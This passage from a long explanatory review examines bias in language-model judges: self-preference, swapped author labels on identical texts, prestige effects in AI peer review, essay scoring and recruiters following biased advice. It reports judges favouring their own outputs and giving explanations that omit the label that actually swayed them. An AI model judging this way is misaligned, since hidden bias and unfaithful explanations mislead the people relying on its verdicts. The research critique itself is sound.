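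Even so, a candidate could miss out on an interview because of the model they used. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used Llama 3.1 8B and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. This pushed about 1.8 of the stronger candidates out of the top 25, in addition to the roughly two who dropped out through random variation in the scores. A hiring audit that tests only for sex and race bias would not detect this effect.

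Measurable features of the letters, most importantly their similarity to the job advertisement, explained almost all the differences between writers. Pagan and colleagues treat these differences as bias, but the judges may have been rewarding better letters. Careers advisers recommend tailoring a letter to the job, and no human recruiters rated these letters.

### Recognition or predictability

Xu and colleagues suggest that models favour their own text because they recognise it. The idea comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Shown two summaries, GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognition,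 the more it preferred its own text. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference, so training alone did not seem to create the preference. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove recognition causes the preference, and that they did not control for the quality of the summaries.

Wataoka and colleagues propose that models simply favour text they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity, which depends on the probability p that a model gives to each successive word or word fragment in a text of length N:

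perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a model. If the model gives every word a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, since it chose words to which it assigned high probability. In Wataoka and colleagues' tests, most models favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, about equally whether or not they had written them. This would explain why models favour each other's text, even if they don't recognise who wrote it. But the researchers could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference.

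Later tests have not settled whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how judge models treat their own and others' outputs among the most predictable texts. Self-preference remained clear for programming tasks but almost vanished for health questions, and it was stronger when a judge recognised its own output. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between recognising an inferior answer as one's own and preferring it. But *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that models tend to identify text they judge to be better as their own. A model that rates an answer highly may therefore both choose it and identify it as its own, which would produce the correlation even if recognition had no effect on the choice.

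The effect that both accounts try to explain may also be exaggerated. On tasks with checkable answers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. Judges sometimes prefer their own wrong answers too, but a judge that can't solve a problem may also be bad at spotting errors in other solutions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, as a baseline. On a mathematics test, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 21.4% chance of being better, and other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the baseline. In a repeat of the news-summary experiment, GPT-4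 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior summaries.

Xu and colleagues did not run this control. They also didn't measure recognition or perplexity, so their experiment can't show which mechanism, if either, caused the preference.

### An instruction and a vote

They tested two remedies aimed at recognition. In the first, they told the judge not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written each summary, and to focus on the quality of the content. In the second, the two smallest Llama models voted alongside the judge, and the majority decided. The table shows the gap in favour of the judge's own summary over the human one, after controlling for quality.

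| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction worked well only for Llama. That doesn't show that Llama had recognised its own writing, because the instruction was about AI text in general. In the medical study, hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

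The vote reduced the gap by at least 60% for every judge, but much of that reduction could come from adding noise, because the two small models had almost no preference between the summaries. GPT-4o votes for its own summary 91% of the time. If the two small models chose at random, at least one would agree with GPT-4o's vote in three cases out of four, and both would vote against it in the remaining case. The panel would then pick GPT-4o's summary 70.5% of the time, and the gap would fall from 82 points to 41.

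Adding two coin flips to the vote would also halve any other preference, including a justified one for the better summary. Xu and colleagues did not report whether the panel still chose the summaries that people preferred. An employer would need to know that before using the vote, because even a judge that picked applicants at random would have no self-preference.

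## Identical texts labelled with different authors

The self-preference experiments compared texts with different wording, so a judge may have been responding to the writing rather than its author. Swapping the author labels on identical texts can separate these two explanations. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used this method to compare race and gender with four other kinds of label. Their judges reacted strongly to a text's date and its author's education, but much less to the author's gender or ethnicity.

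The six judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-235B and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Each compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The researchers invented a label for each text, such as "Story 1 was written recently (in 2025)," and put the labels below the two texts in the prompt. Other labels gave the source as a human, a human expert, a language model or unknown, or described the author as old or young, male or female, Black or White, educated or uneducated. The judge then picked the better text and gave a brief reason.

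### Two meanings of verdict shift

Marioriyad and colleagues define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped. But their tables contain a signed difference in selection rates, which is how often the judge picked the first text under one labelling minus how often it picked that same text with the labels swapped.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, tested only source and date labels, on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the first of two factual answers carried a 2025 label and the other a 1950 label, GPT-4o picked the first 72% of the time. With the labels swapped, it picked the first 42% of the time, so the signed difference is 30 points.

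Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this figure. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of stories under both arrangements of the ethnicity labels:

| Judge's choice under the two arrangements | Pairs | Verdict flipped |
|---|---|---|
| First story both times | 45 | No |
| Second story both times | 35 | No |
| Whichever story has the "Black" label | 11 | Yes |
| Whichever story has the "White" label | 9 | Yes |

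The labels flipped 20% of the verdicts, but the signed difference is only 2 points, because the judge picked the first story 56 times when it had the "Black" label (45 + 11) and 54 times when it had the "White" label (45 + 9). A judge with two flips, both towards the "Black" label, would have the same signed difference. GPT-4o's rates of 72% and 42% could result from anywhere between 30 and 86 flipped verdicts out of 100.

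The signed difference is therefore a net measure, like the callback gap, and the share of flips corresponds to the number of discordant pairs.

### Date, education and age

The next table gives signed differences in percentage points. A positive number favours the label named first.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950, stories | Educated over uneducated, answers | Educated over uneducated, stories | Old over young author, answers | Old over young author, stories |
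|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 14 | 19 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 36 | 35 | 13 | 31 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 51 | 74 | 17 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 32 | 65 | 21 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 36 | 46 | 7 | 15 |

The favoured label's share of verdicts is 50% plus half the signed difference, so Qwen's 74 points mean that it chose the "educated" author's story 87% of the time. All six judges favoured texts labelled as new and texts attributed to old authors.

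Some of these effects could be reasonable. A factual answer from 1950 may be out of date, and a judge that can't check the facts has a reason to consider the author's education. The date matters less for stories, and five of the six judges did react less to it there. GPT-4o's shift fell from 30 points to 16, and Llama's from 37 to 14. But these reasons don't justify Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift on stories, or the effect of education, which was larger for stories than for factual answers in four of the six judges, even though they could read the whole story.

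### Human, expert and model authors

Marioriyad and colleagues report that judges most favoured texts labelled as written by experts, followed by other humans, language models and unknown sources. GPT-4o favoured the human label over the unknown one by 7 points on factual answers and 14 on stories, and the model label over the unknown one by 4 points on both. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same order, with gaps of 2 to 7 points.

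The top of the ranking is uncertain because the researchers did not directly compare the expert label with the label for other humans. They tested the expert label only on factual answers and only against an unknown source, where it moved GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. They infer that experts rank above other humans because the human label moved choices by 7 points. Nearly all of GPT-4o's source and date figures are identical in the 2025 and 2026 papers, so the later paper is not an independent replication.

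Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, also tested the effect of human and AI labels. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose the passage that better matched the intended style. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels, and 64.1% with the labels reversed.

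That is a shift of 34.3 points towards the human label, compared with 13.7 points among people. Queneau's fame doesn't explain the shift, because the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect on the models. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the shift was 25.8 points. Both shifts are well above the 6 and 16 points by which GPT-4o favoured human over model labels in the 2026 study. The judges and the task were different, and models may particularly associate imitating a literary style with human writers.

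Judges often prefer model-written text when it has no label, but they mark text down when a label attributes it to a model. These results fit poorly with the idea that models favour their own text because they recognise it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) told four models that they had written the statements they were evaluating. Three of the four agreed with the statements less than when no source was given. Agreeing with a statement is not the same as rating its quality, but a simple preference for one's own work should have increased agreement.

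A source's credibility also matters when the source offers an opinion on the work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested notes that claimed to give the right verdict. These notes swayed LLM judges most when attributed to a domain expert and least when attributed to another LLM judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as little effect as filler text of the same length.

### Explanations that leave out the label

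Marioriyad and colleagues also measured cue acknowledgment, the share of explanations that explicitly mention the label. In *The Silent Judge*, it was zero for every label and both judges. In the later study, the six judges' explanations never mentioned the author's age in story comparisons, or the author's gender in either task. Claude 3 Haiku's explanations never mentioned the date of a story, despite the model's 71-point shift.

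Gemma and Qwen were the exceptions. For factual answers, Qwen mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations and the date in 57%, while Gemma mentioned them in 58% and 46%. Mentioning these details did not make the models less biased. For stories, Qwen's mentions of education fell to 13%, while its preference for educated authors rose from 51 to 74 points.

The same two judges often mentioned ethnicity on factual answers, Gemma in 25% of explanations and Qwen in 46%, yet their signed differences were 0 and 3 points. They may have mentioned the label only to dismiss it, or it may have led them to choose the Black author in some pairs and the White author in others, so that the effects cancelled out. The share of flipped verdicts would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the paper does not report it.

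The prompt's format may partly account for what the explanations left out. It required the choice first and the reason second, so a model that followed this order was committed to a choice before it began to explain. For factual answers, the prompt also listed correctness and clarity as criteria, so a short explanation in those terms followed the instructions. Asking for reasons before the verdict might reveal more, though written reasoning did not reveal the racial preference in the hiring test with Meta's company text.

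### Whether 100 pairs can show neutrality

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively neutral on gender and ethnicity. These are the signed differences behind that conclusion, in percentage points:

| Judge | Gender (male minus female), answers | Gender (male minus female), stories | Ethnicity (Black minus White), answers | Ethnicity (Black minus White), stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
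| GPT-4o | +2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +4 | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +1 | −3 | 0 | +7 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2 | +2 | −3 | +5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −5 | −6 | −2 | +4 |
| Llama 3 70B | −4 | −2 | +5 | +8 |

McNemar's test, described earlier, treats each flipped verdict as a coin toss. Five tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, and six about 3% of the time. So with 100 pairs, a difference smaller than 6 points can't be significant at the usual 5% level, even if every flip goes the same way. This means 21 of the 24 results in the table can't be significant. The other three would be significant only if few or no verdicts had flipped in the opposite direction.

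A rough calculation gives the size of effect that such a test would usually detect. If f is the share of verdicts that flip and n is the number of pairs, the standard error of a small signed difference is about:

√(f / n)

The paper doesn't give f, the share of pairs in which changing the label flips the verdict. 10% is a reasonable guess, since the verdicts differed in 2% to 15% of pairs in the hiring comparison of fourteen models. With 100 pairs, the standard error is then √(0.10 / 100), or 3.2 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detection, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 9 points. If 20% of verdicts flip, it must be about 12.5 points.

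Most racial and gender gaps in the hiring audits were around 1 to 3 points. A study with 100 pairs would detect a true gap of 2 points at most about one time in ten. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 2,000 pairs, and Gao and colleagues used 24,024. The labels study can therefore show that gender and ethnicity have much less influence than education does in Qwen or Claude 3 Haiku, but it can't rule out that they have more influence than in hiring.

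The ethnicity results for stories suggest a possible preference for the Black author. Five of the six judges favoured that author, one was exactly neutral, and the average shift was 4.5 points. The paper calls the shifts mixed in direction, which is true of the factual answers (average −0.3) but not of the stories. If the judges were independent and each flipped 10% of its verdicts, 4.5 points would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero. However, they all read the same stories, and the pattern was noticed only after the results were known, so it needs further testing before it can count as a finding.

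The twelve gender results average 1.2 points in favour of women, which is compatible both with no preference and with a gap like those in hiring. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5 and 6 points in the two tasks. It also had the largest gender gap of the fourteen models that judged the same applicants, 5.8 points in favour of women. The similarity may be a coincidence, but Claude 3 Haiku's results in the two tasks fit poorly with the paper's claim that no judge had a consistent preference across both.

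Lukassen and colleagues provide better evidence of near-neutrality. They tested identity notes on much newer judges and counted flipped verdicts, so opposite effects could not cancel out.

Some identity labels change how models judge a text. Germani and Spitale had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 political, social and health topics, each under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. All four models agreed less when the stated author was "a person from China". DeepSeek's agreement was 6.2 points lower overall than when no source was stated, and 24.4 points lower on international politics.

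DeepSeek gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was labelled "a person" and 0% when the author was labelled "a person from China". Its explanation did refer to the label, saying that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Ethnicity has no such obvious connection to an explanation of a scientific fact, which may be why it had less effect there.

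### Labels and names

An explicit label may make models more cautious than a name does. Two stories marked "Black" and "White" resemble a bias test much more than a résumé headed Tamika Williams does. If post-training teaches models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, they could appear neutral with labels and still react to names.

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested a version of this idea with 100 everyday dilemmas, each with one option that was better for a particular person. Some prompts stated the person's race and gender, while others hid them in a logic puzzle. Across 13 models, the person's identity turned decisions against them 4.4 percentage points more often when it was hidden in the puzzle. Nearly all the models solved more than 93% of the puzzles, so they could usually infer the person's race and gender.

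This is weaker support than it seems, because the rate rose by similar amounts for men (4.4 points) and women (3.9 points), and it rose for White people too, so the change was not a new gap between groups. A control experiment also indicated that most of the effect in smaller models came from having to solve a puzzle. When names replaced the labels, outcomes became less favourable in nine of 14 models and more favourable in five, a split that chance could easily produce.

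Other evidence suggests that labels can produce larger differences between groups than names do. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models. They indicated the user's race with a label, a first name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. Black and White names led to almost the same advice on average, whereas labels and dialect often led to different advice. The direction of the racial gap depended on the type of cue in eight of the nine combinations of model and task.

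One reason is that the models often didn't infer race from a name. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from a label, but at most 36% of the time from a name. The prompt gave only a first name, and the models could answer "unknown". Models in the Texas teaching audit did far better with fuller applications. Tonneau and colleagues also found that the race a model inferred usually predicted its advice better than the race the researchers meant to signal.

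Two results from earlier sections fit this pattern. Claude 2.0's preference for Black people over White people was clear only when the text stated their race, and an explicit gender field slightly increased the preference for women in Rozado's CV comparisons. In both cases the label strengthened a preference for the group that employers have traditionally disadvantaged, and the lean towards Black authors in the story test is in the same direction. If labels do make models cautious, that caution may itself produce a preference.

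Names can also trigger caution. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) describes a model that refused to answer a stereotyping question when the prompt contained the label "Muslim" or the name "Mohammed", but gave a stereotyped answer about "a person who prays five times a day". Explicit and indirect cues overlap only partly inside the models. In *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), the neurons linked to explicit mentions of race corresponded to words such as "Asian" and "Black", while those linked to indirect mentions corresponded to countries and regions. A judge that is neutral towards a label may therefore still react to a name, or the reverse.

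## Author names and institutions in reviews of research papers

In the label experiments, an invented author's education changed many verdicts on short answers and stories. Research papers usually give similar information by listing their authors' names and universities, and language models now help to review them. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, note that the 2026 AAAI conference gave the committee members who decided on papers an AI-generated review of each of the 22,977 fully reviewed papers. When researchers changed only the author details on a paper, a prestigious university usually raised the model's rating slightly. Gender and race had smaller and less consistent effects.

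### Ten papers under forty names

In *Prestige over merit*, first released in 2025, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini ten articles from *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They attributed each article in turn to 40 invented authors, whose names suggested men and women of several ethnic groups. They paired each name with Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious public universities in the same states, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus. The model acted as an editor in some requests and as a specialist reviewer in others. They repeated every combination 50 times and added some blind reviews, for a total of 402,500 responses.

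A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, less than one point on a score of 80 out of 100. It also raised the share of reviews recommending rejection by 0.5 percentage points, from a base of 6.7%, but this was barely significant (p = 0.045). Women's and Black authors' names changed the quality scores by 0.3% at most. Gender mattered more in combination with prestige. The gap between women and men in recommended rejections was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at the two less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, and this difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

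Howell and colleagues' most prominent figure is less secure. They report that naming an author reduced recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. But only 500 reviews of this kind were blind, and 41 of them (8.2%) recommended rejection. At the average rate, 33 or 34 would have done so, and chance alone typically moves such a count by five or six. The paper gives a much smaller margin of error, probably because it groups responses by author name, which puts all the blind reviews in one group.

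### Sixteen institutions and nine models

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine language models, most of them small, rate 252 papers from 1 to 10. The papers had been submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025, and half had been accepted. Each version of a paper named a single author from one of 16 institutions. Eight of these were highly ranked, such as MIT and ETH Zurich, and eight were ranked lower, such as Savannah State University in Georgia and the University of Lagos. Each institution appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's, so every paper had 16 versions from higher-ranked institutions and 16 from lower-ranked ones, which allowed 256 comparisons between the two groups.

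All nine models favoured the higher-ranked institutions, though most comparisons were ties. For accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher-ranked institution a better rating in 25.2% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 7.4%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were only 1.7% and 1.1%.

The researchers matched the names to each institution's country, so some of the effect could come from nationality or ethnicity. Comparing American universities avoids this problem, because the researchers used the same two names for all of them. With Gemini, MIT won 25.9% of its comparisons with lower-ranked institutions, while Savannah State won 6.2% of its comparisons with higher-ranked ones. Savannah State had the lowest win rate of all 16 institutions in five of the nine models. It is a historically Black university, and the earlier test with Howard and Morehouse suggests that models may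 infer race as well as prestige from the name of a college.

An author's record had a larger effect than the institution. One test compared an author with 100 publications at top venues to an author with none, and another compared a senior researcher to an undergraduate. When GPT-4o mini rated accepted papers from lower-ranked institutions, it scored 52% of them higher with the well-published author and none higher with the unpublished author. It favoured the senior researcher for 32% of these papers and the undergraduate for 3%. Gender effects varied by model. Mistral Small leaned towards women, for example, while Llama 3.1 8B leaned slightly towards men in most conditions. The study did not test race separately.

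Some of these reviews mentioned the cue, unlike most of the explanations in the hiring and label experiments. One review by QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from China's Alibaba, described an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon as "a good sign". Another included the remark that Savannah State might not be a top institution "but that shouldn't affect the review", and gave the paper a 7. The same paper got an 8 when the listed affiliation was Tsinghua University. Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the bias and don't report how common such remarks were.

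### Stated ratings and probability-based ratings

Before a model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call the rating it actually writes the hard rating. Their soft rating is the average of all ten possible ratings, weighted by those probabilities:

soft rating = Σ r × P(r)

Suppose a model gives the following probabilities for the same paper from two universities:

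| University | P(5) | P(6) | P(7) | Hard rating | Soft rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 6 | 6.20 |
| Lower-ranked | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 6 | 6.10 |

The most likely answer is 6 in both cases, so the hard ratings tie. The soft ratings differ because the university made a 7 slightly more likely and a 5 slightly less likely. The researchers could calculate soft ratings for the seven open models. The table gives these models' results for accepted papers, with wins for higher-ranked institutions before the slash and wins for lower-ranked ones after it. The last two columns leave out ties.

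| Model | Hard rating, wins | Soft rating, wins | Higher-ranked share of hard wins | Higher-ranked share of soft wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% | 68.6% / 26.6% | 74% | 72% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6% / 9.5% | 52.8% / 44.5% | 59% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% / 2.0% | 52.1% / 35.4% | 56% | 60% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% / 5.5% | 65.3% / 29.8% | 72% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8% / 9.4% | 53.0% / 44.1% | 58% | 55% |
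| QwQ 32B | 22.7% / 9.8% | 49.8% / 29.6% | 70% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% | 56.8% / 27.7% | 61% | 67% |

Macharla Vasu and colleagues point to the jump from 4.3% to 68.6% for Ministral 8B as evidence of a hidden bias that post-training may have masked. Rounding is a simpler explanation. A difference of 0.01 counts as a win in the soft ratings, so nearly all ties disappear, and the win rate doesn't measure the size of the preference. With ties excluded, five of the seven models favoured the higher-ranked institutions slightly less often in soft ratings than in hard ratings. The researchers also didn't test the models before post-training, which would be the direct way to look for masking.

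Small differences in probability-weighted ratings could still matter if a conference used them to rank papers. Leysen and colleagues tested this with a different cue, the statement in which authors declare how they used AI. One of their reviewers was Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities instead of text. In a simulation, they accepted the best-rated 27.4% of 150 papers, then changed one accepted paper's statement to say that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. With ordinary ratings from reviewers that showed a significant penalty, this change led to the rejection of 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers than repeating the review did. With Jev's probability-weighted rating, the increase was 77 points. A finer scale breaks ties between similar papers, so a small penalty can push a paper below many others.

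### How often the institution changed the decision

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also simulated acceptance decisions for four models. They set a cutoff using ratings given without author details, then counted the papers that crossed it when they added an institution.

| Model | Accepted papers now rejected: higher-ranked / lower-ranked | Rejected papers now accepted: higher-ranked / lower-ranked |
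|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 19.0% / 23.0% | 7.1% / 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 17.5% / 23.8% | 6.3% / 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% / 7.9% | 21.4% / 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% / 17.5% | 16.7% / 10.3% |

QwQ accepted 21.4% of the previously rejected papers when they came from a higher-ranked institution, but it also accepted 17.5% when they came from a lower-ranked one, so most of the change was not due to prestige. The effect of prestige is the difference between the two rates, which was 2 to 6 percentage points for rejected papers and 4 to 7 for accepted ones, or three to nine papers out of 126.

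The cutoff may also be too low. The researchers describe it as the 31.7th percentile of the ratings, to match ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7%. If that description is literally correct, the cutoff would accept about two thirds of papers instead of one third.

### Famous economists and invented names

Both studies cite an earlier experiment, *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025). Its main part tested whether four models could recognise quality in 1,220 economics papers, and all four tended to give higher ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals. The bias test used 330 of the papers, and each model gave 8,910 ratings on a scale from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). The table shows the change in rating from a blind version of the same paper, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

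| Author detail | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading male economist | +0.39* | +0.03 | +0.40* | +0.23* |
| Leading female economist | +0.29* | −0.04 | +0.35* | +0.18* |
| Invented man's name | +0.09* | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Invented woman's name | +0.10* | −0.08* | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22* | +0.12* | +0.12* | +0.11* |
| Harvard | +0.24* | +0.08 | +0.12* | +0.18* |
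| Chulalongkorn University, Thailand | +0.03 | −0.15* | −0.08* | −0.02 |

A leading male economist's name raised GPT-4o mini's rating of a paper by more than the 0.30-point gap between papers in the top 25 journals and those in journals ranked 51 to 75. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also report that papers were rated lower under leading women's names than under leading men's. This difference may reflect fame instead of gender, because the five men may be better known than the five women, and three of the four models rated invented women's names no lower than invented men's. The study did not test race.

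Human reviewers also respond to fame, perhaps more strongly than models do. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), who invited 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. Reviewers recommended rejection 23% of the time when they saw only the laureate's name, 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the junior author's. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* describes a smaller test by von Wedel and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's acceptance rates for 30 abstracts differed by 1.7% between institutions, compared with 12.5% in earlier research on people. None of these experiments gave people and models the same papers under the same conditions, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable.

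### An apparent null result

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) found no effect of affiliation in two open models that reviewed 165 ICLR papers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave average scores of 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones, and Pixtral-Large gave 7.13 and 7.08. These differences are 0.8% and 0.7% of the score, about the same as the effects that Howell and colleagues call robust. The two studies therefore differ mainly on whether an effect of this size is distinguishable from zero.

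The models also had little room to show a preference. Without figures, they gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. The obscure institutions were invented, so the test did not cover real universities with low reputations.

Models don't favour high status in every academic decision. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), models played a professor who could share an article, dataset or CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, mainly those from low-income countries, while two small open models favoured people from the Global North. The preference appeared only when models had to choose between people. In a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved every request.

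### Whether prestige is ever relevant

Howell and colleagues argue that prestige carried no information in their experiment, because the papers were identical. This holds for the researchers, who assigned the universities at random, but nothing available to the model showed that the assignment was random. Among real papers, the university may help to predict quality, though it may not add anything once a reviewer has read the paper.

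A simple statistical model gives the answer. Suppose true quality averages 7 at one university and 6 at another, and varies around each average with standard deviation s. If a reviewer's reading of a paper has a typical error of e, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × university average, where w = s² / (s² + e²)

If the reading is perfect, e is zero, w is 1 and the university has no influence. If e equals s, w is one half, and two papers that read equally well should differ by half a point. So prestige is irrelevant only if the reading reveals everything that matters. Models' readings reveal much less than that. Alharbi inserted 145 detectable errors into papers, and the two models found only 12% of them with an ordinary prompt. A paper also can't fully show how carefully its authors collected the data.

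This is a weak defence of the models' behaviour, because a reviewer who uses prestige as evidence needs accurate beliefs about it. Howell and colleagues had a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for their invented authors. It gave tenure to authors at Harvard and Stanford far more often than to those at the less prestigious universities, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. Even with accurate beliefs, reviewers are supposed to judge the work, and a good paper from a little-known university would still lose marks because other papers from there are weaker on average. Prestige would also be counted twice if the editor considered it too.

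Removing author details is the obvious remedy, and it is easier to enforce with a model than with a person who may know the field. But a model can sometimes still recognise a paper. GPT-4o-mini initially identified who really wrote six of the ten papers in the study by Howell and colleagues, probably because earlier versions or news coverage were in its training data. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this.

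### Student essays without names

Even an anonymous essay can reveal something about its writer. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave 5,592 essays by American school students to GPT-4o without identifying the writers. In separate sessions, the model guessed each writer's gender, guessed whether English was their first language, and scored the essay from 1 to 6.

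GPT-4o declined to guess gender for 92% of essays but almost always guessed first language. Its average accuracy on first language across six topics was 82%, lower than the 92% it would have averaged by always answering "native", since most of the students were native speakers. The best evidence that the model could recognise non-native writing comes from the essays on distance learning, a quarter of which were by non-native speakers. On that topic, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "native".

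When GPT-4o had correctly guessed first language, its scores differed from human scores by 0.21 points more for non-native speakers than for native speakers. When it had guessed wrongly or not at all, its scores differed from human scores by 0.04 points less for non-native speakers. Gender made little difference in either case.

These figures measure only the size of the errors, so they don't show whether GPT-4o scored non-native speakers too low or too high. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes a study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) in which a version of GPT-3.5 trained to score essays was more lenient than human raters towards Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers, especially German speakers.

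The study also doesn't show that recognising a non-native speaker caused the larger errors. Essays with obvious signs of a second language may simply be harder to score. A swap test could isolate the effect of a name or a university, but researchers can't remove the signs of a writer's first language without changing the writing, and some of those changes, such as correcting the grammar, should affect the mark.

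## Recruiters who follow biased advice, and the law on hiring tools

The experiments so far treated a model's choice as the final decision, but in practice a recruiter often sees the model's recommendation and then decides. The EU's AI Act, which classifies recruitment as a high-risk use of AI (cited in Kitahara and Yamaguchi), calls for this kind of human oversight. Oversight only helps if recruiters notice biased advice and overrule it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested 528 people and found that they mostly followed the biased advice.

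### Screening with simulated advice

The researchers recruited US participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant screened candidates for jobs that were either well paid, such as nurse practitioner, or badly paid, such as housekeeper. For each job, they had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Four of the men were qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant. Their names and the organisations they belonged to signalled their race, and other people had rated their work histories as similar in quality. The fifth man was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

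The first trial came without advice. The other three came with balanced, moderately biased or extremely biased recommendations, in random order. No language model gave this advice. To set the moderate level, the researchers ran the three embedding models from Wilson and Caliskan's ranking test on the new résumés, and the models favoured White candidates about three quarters of the time. The researchers also tested the reverse preference. The extreme advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

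The table shows how often participants chose both White candidates and only one of the others.

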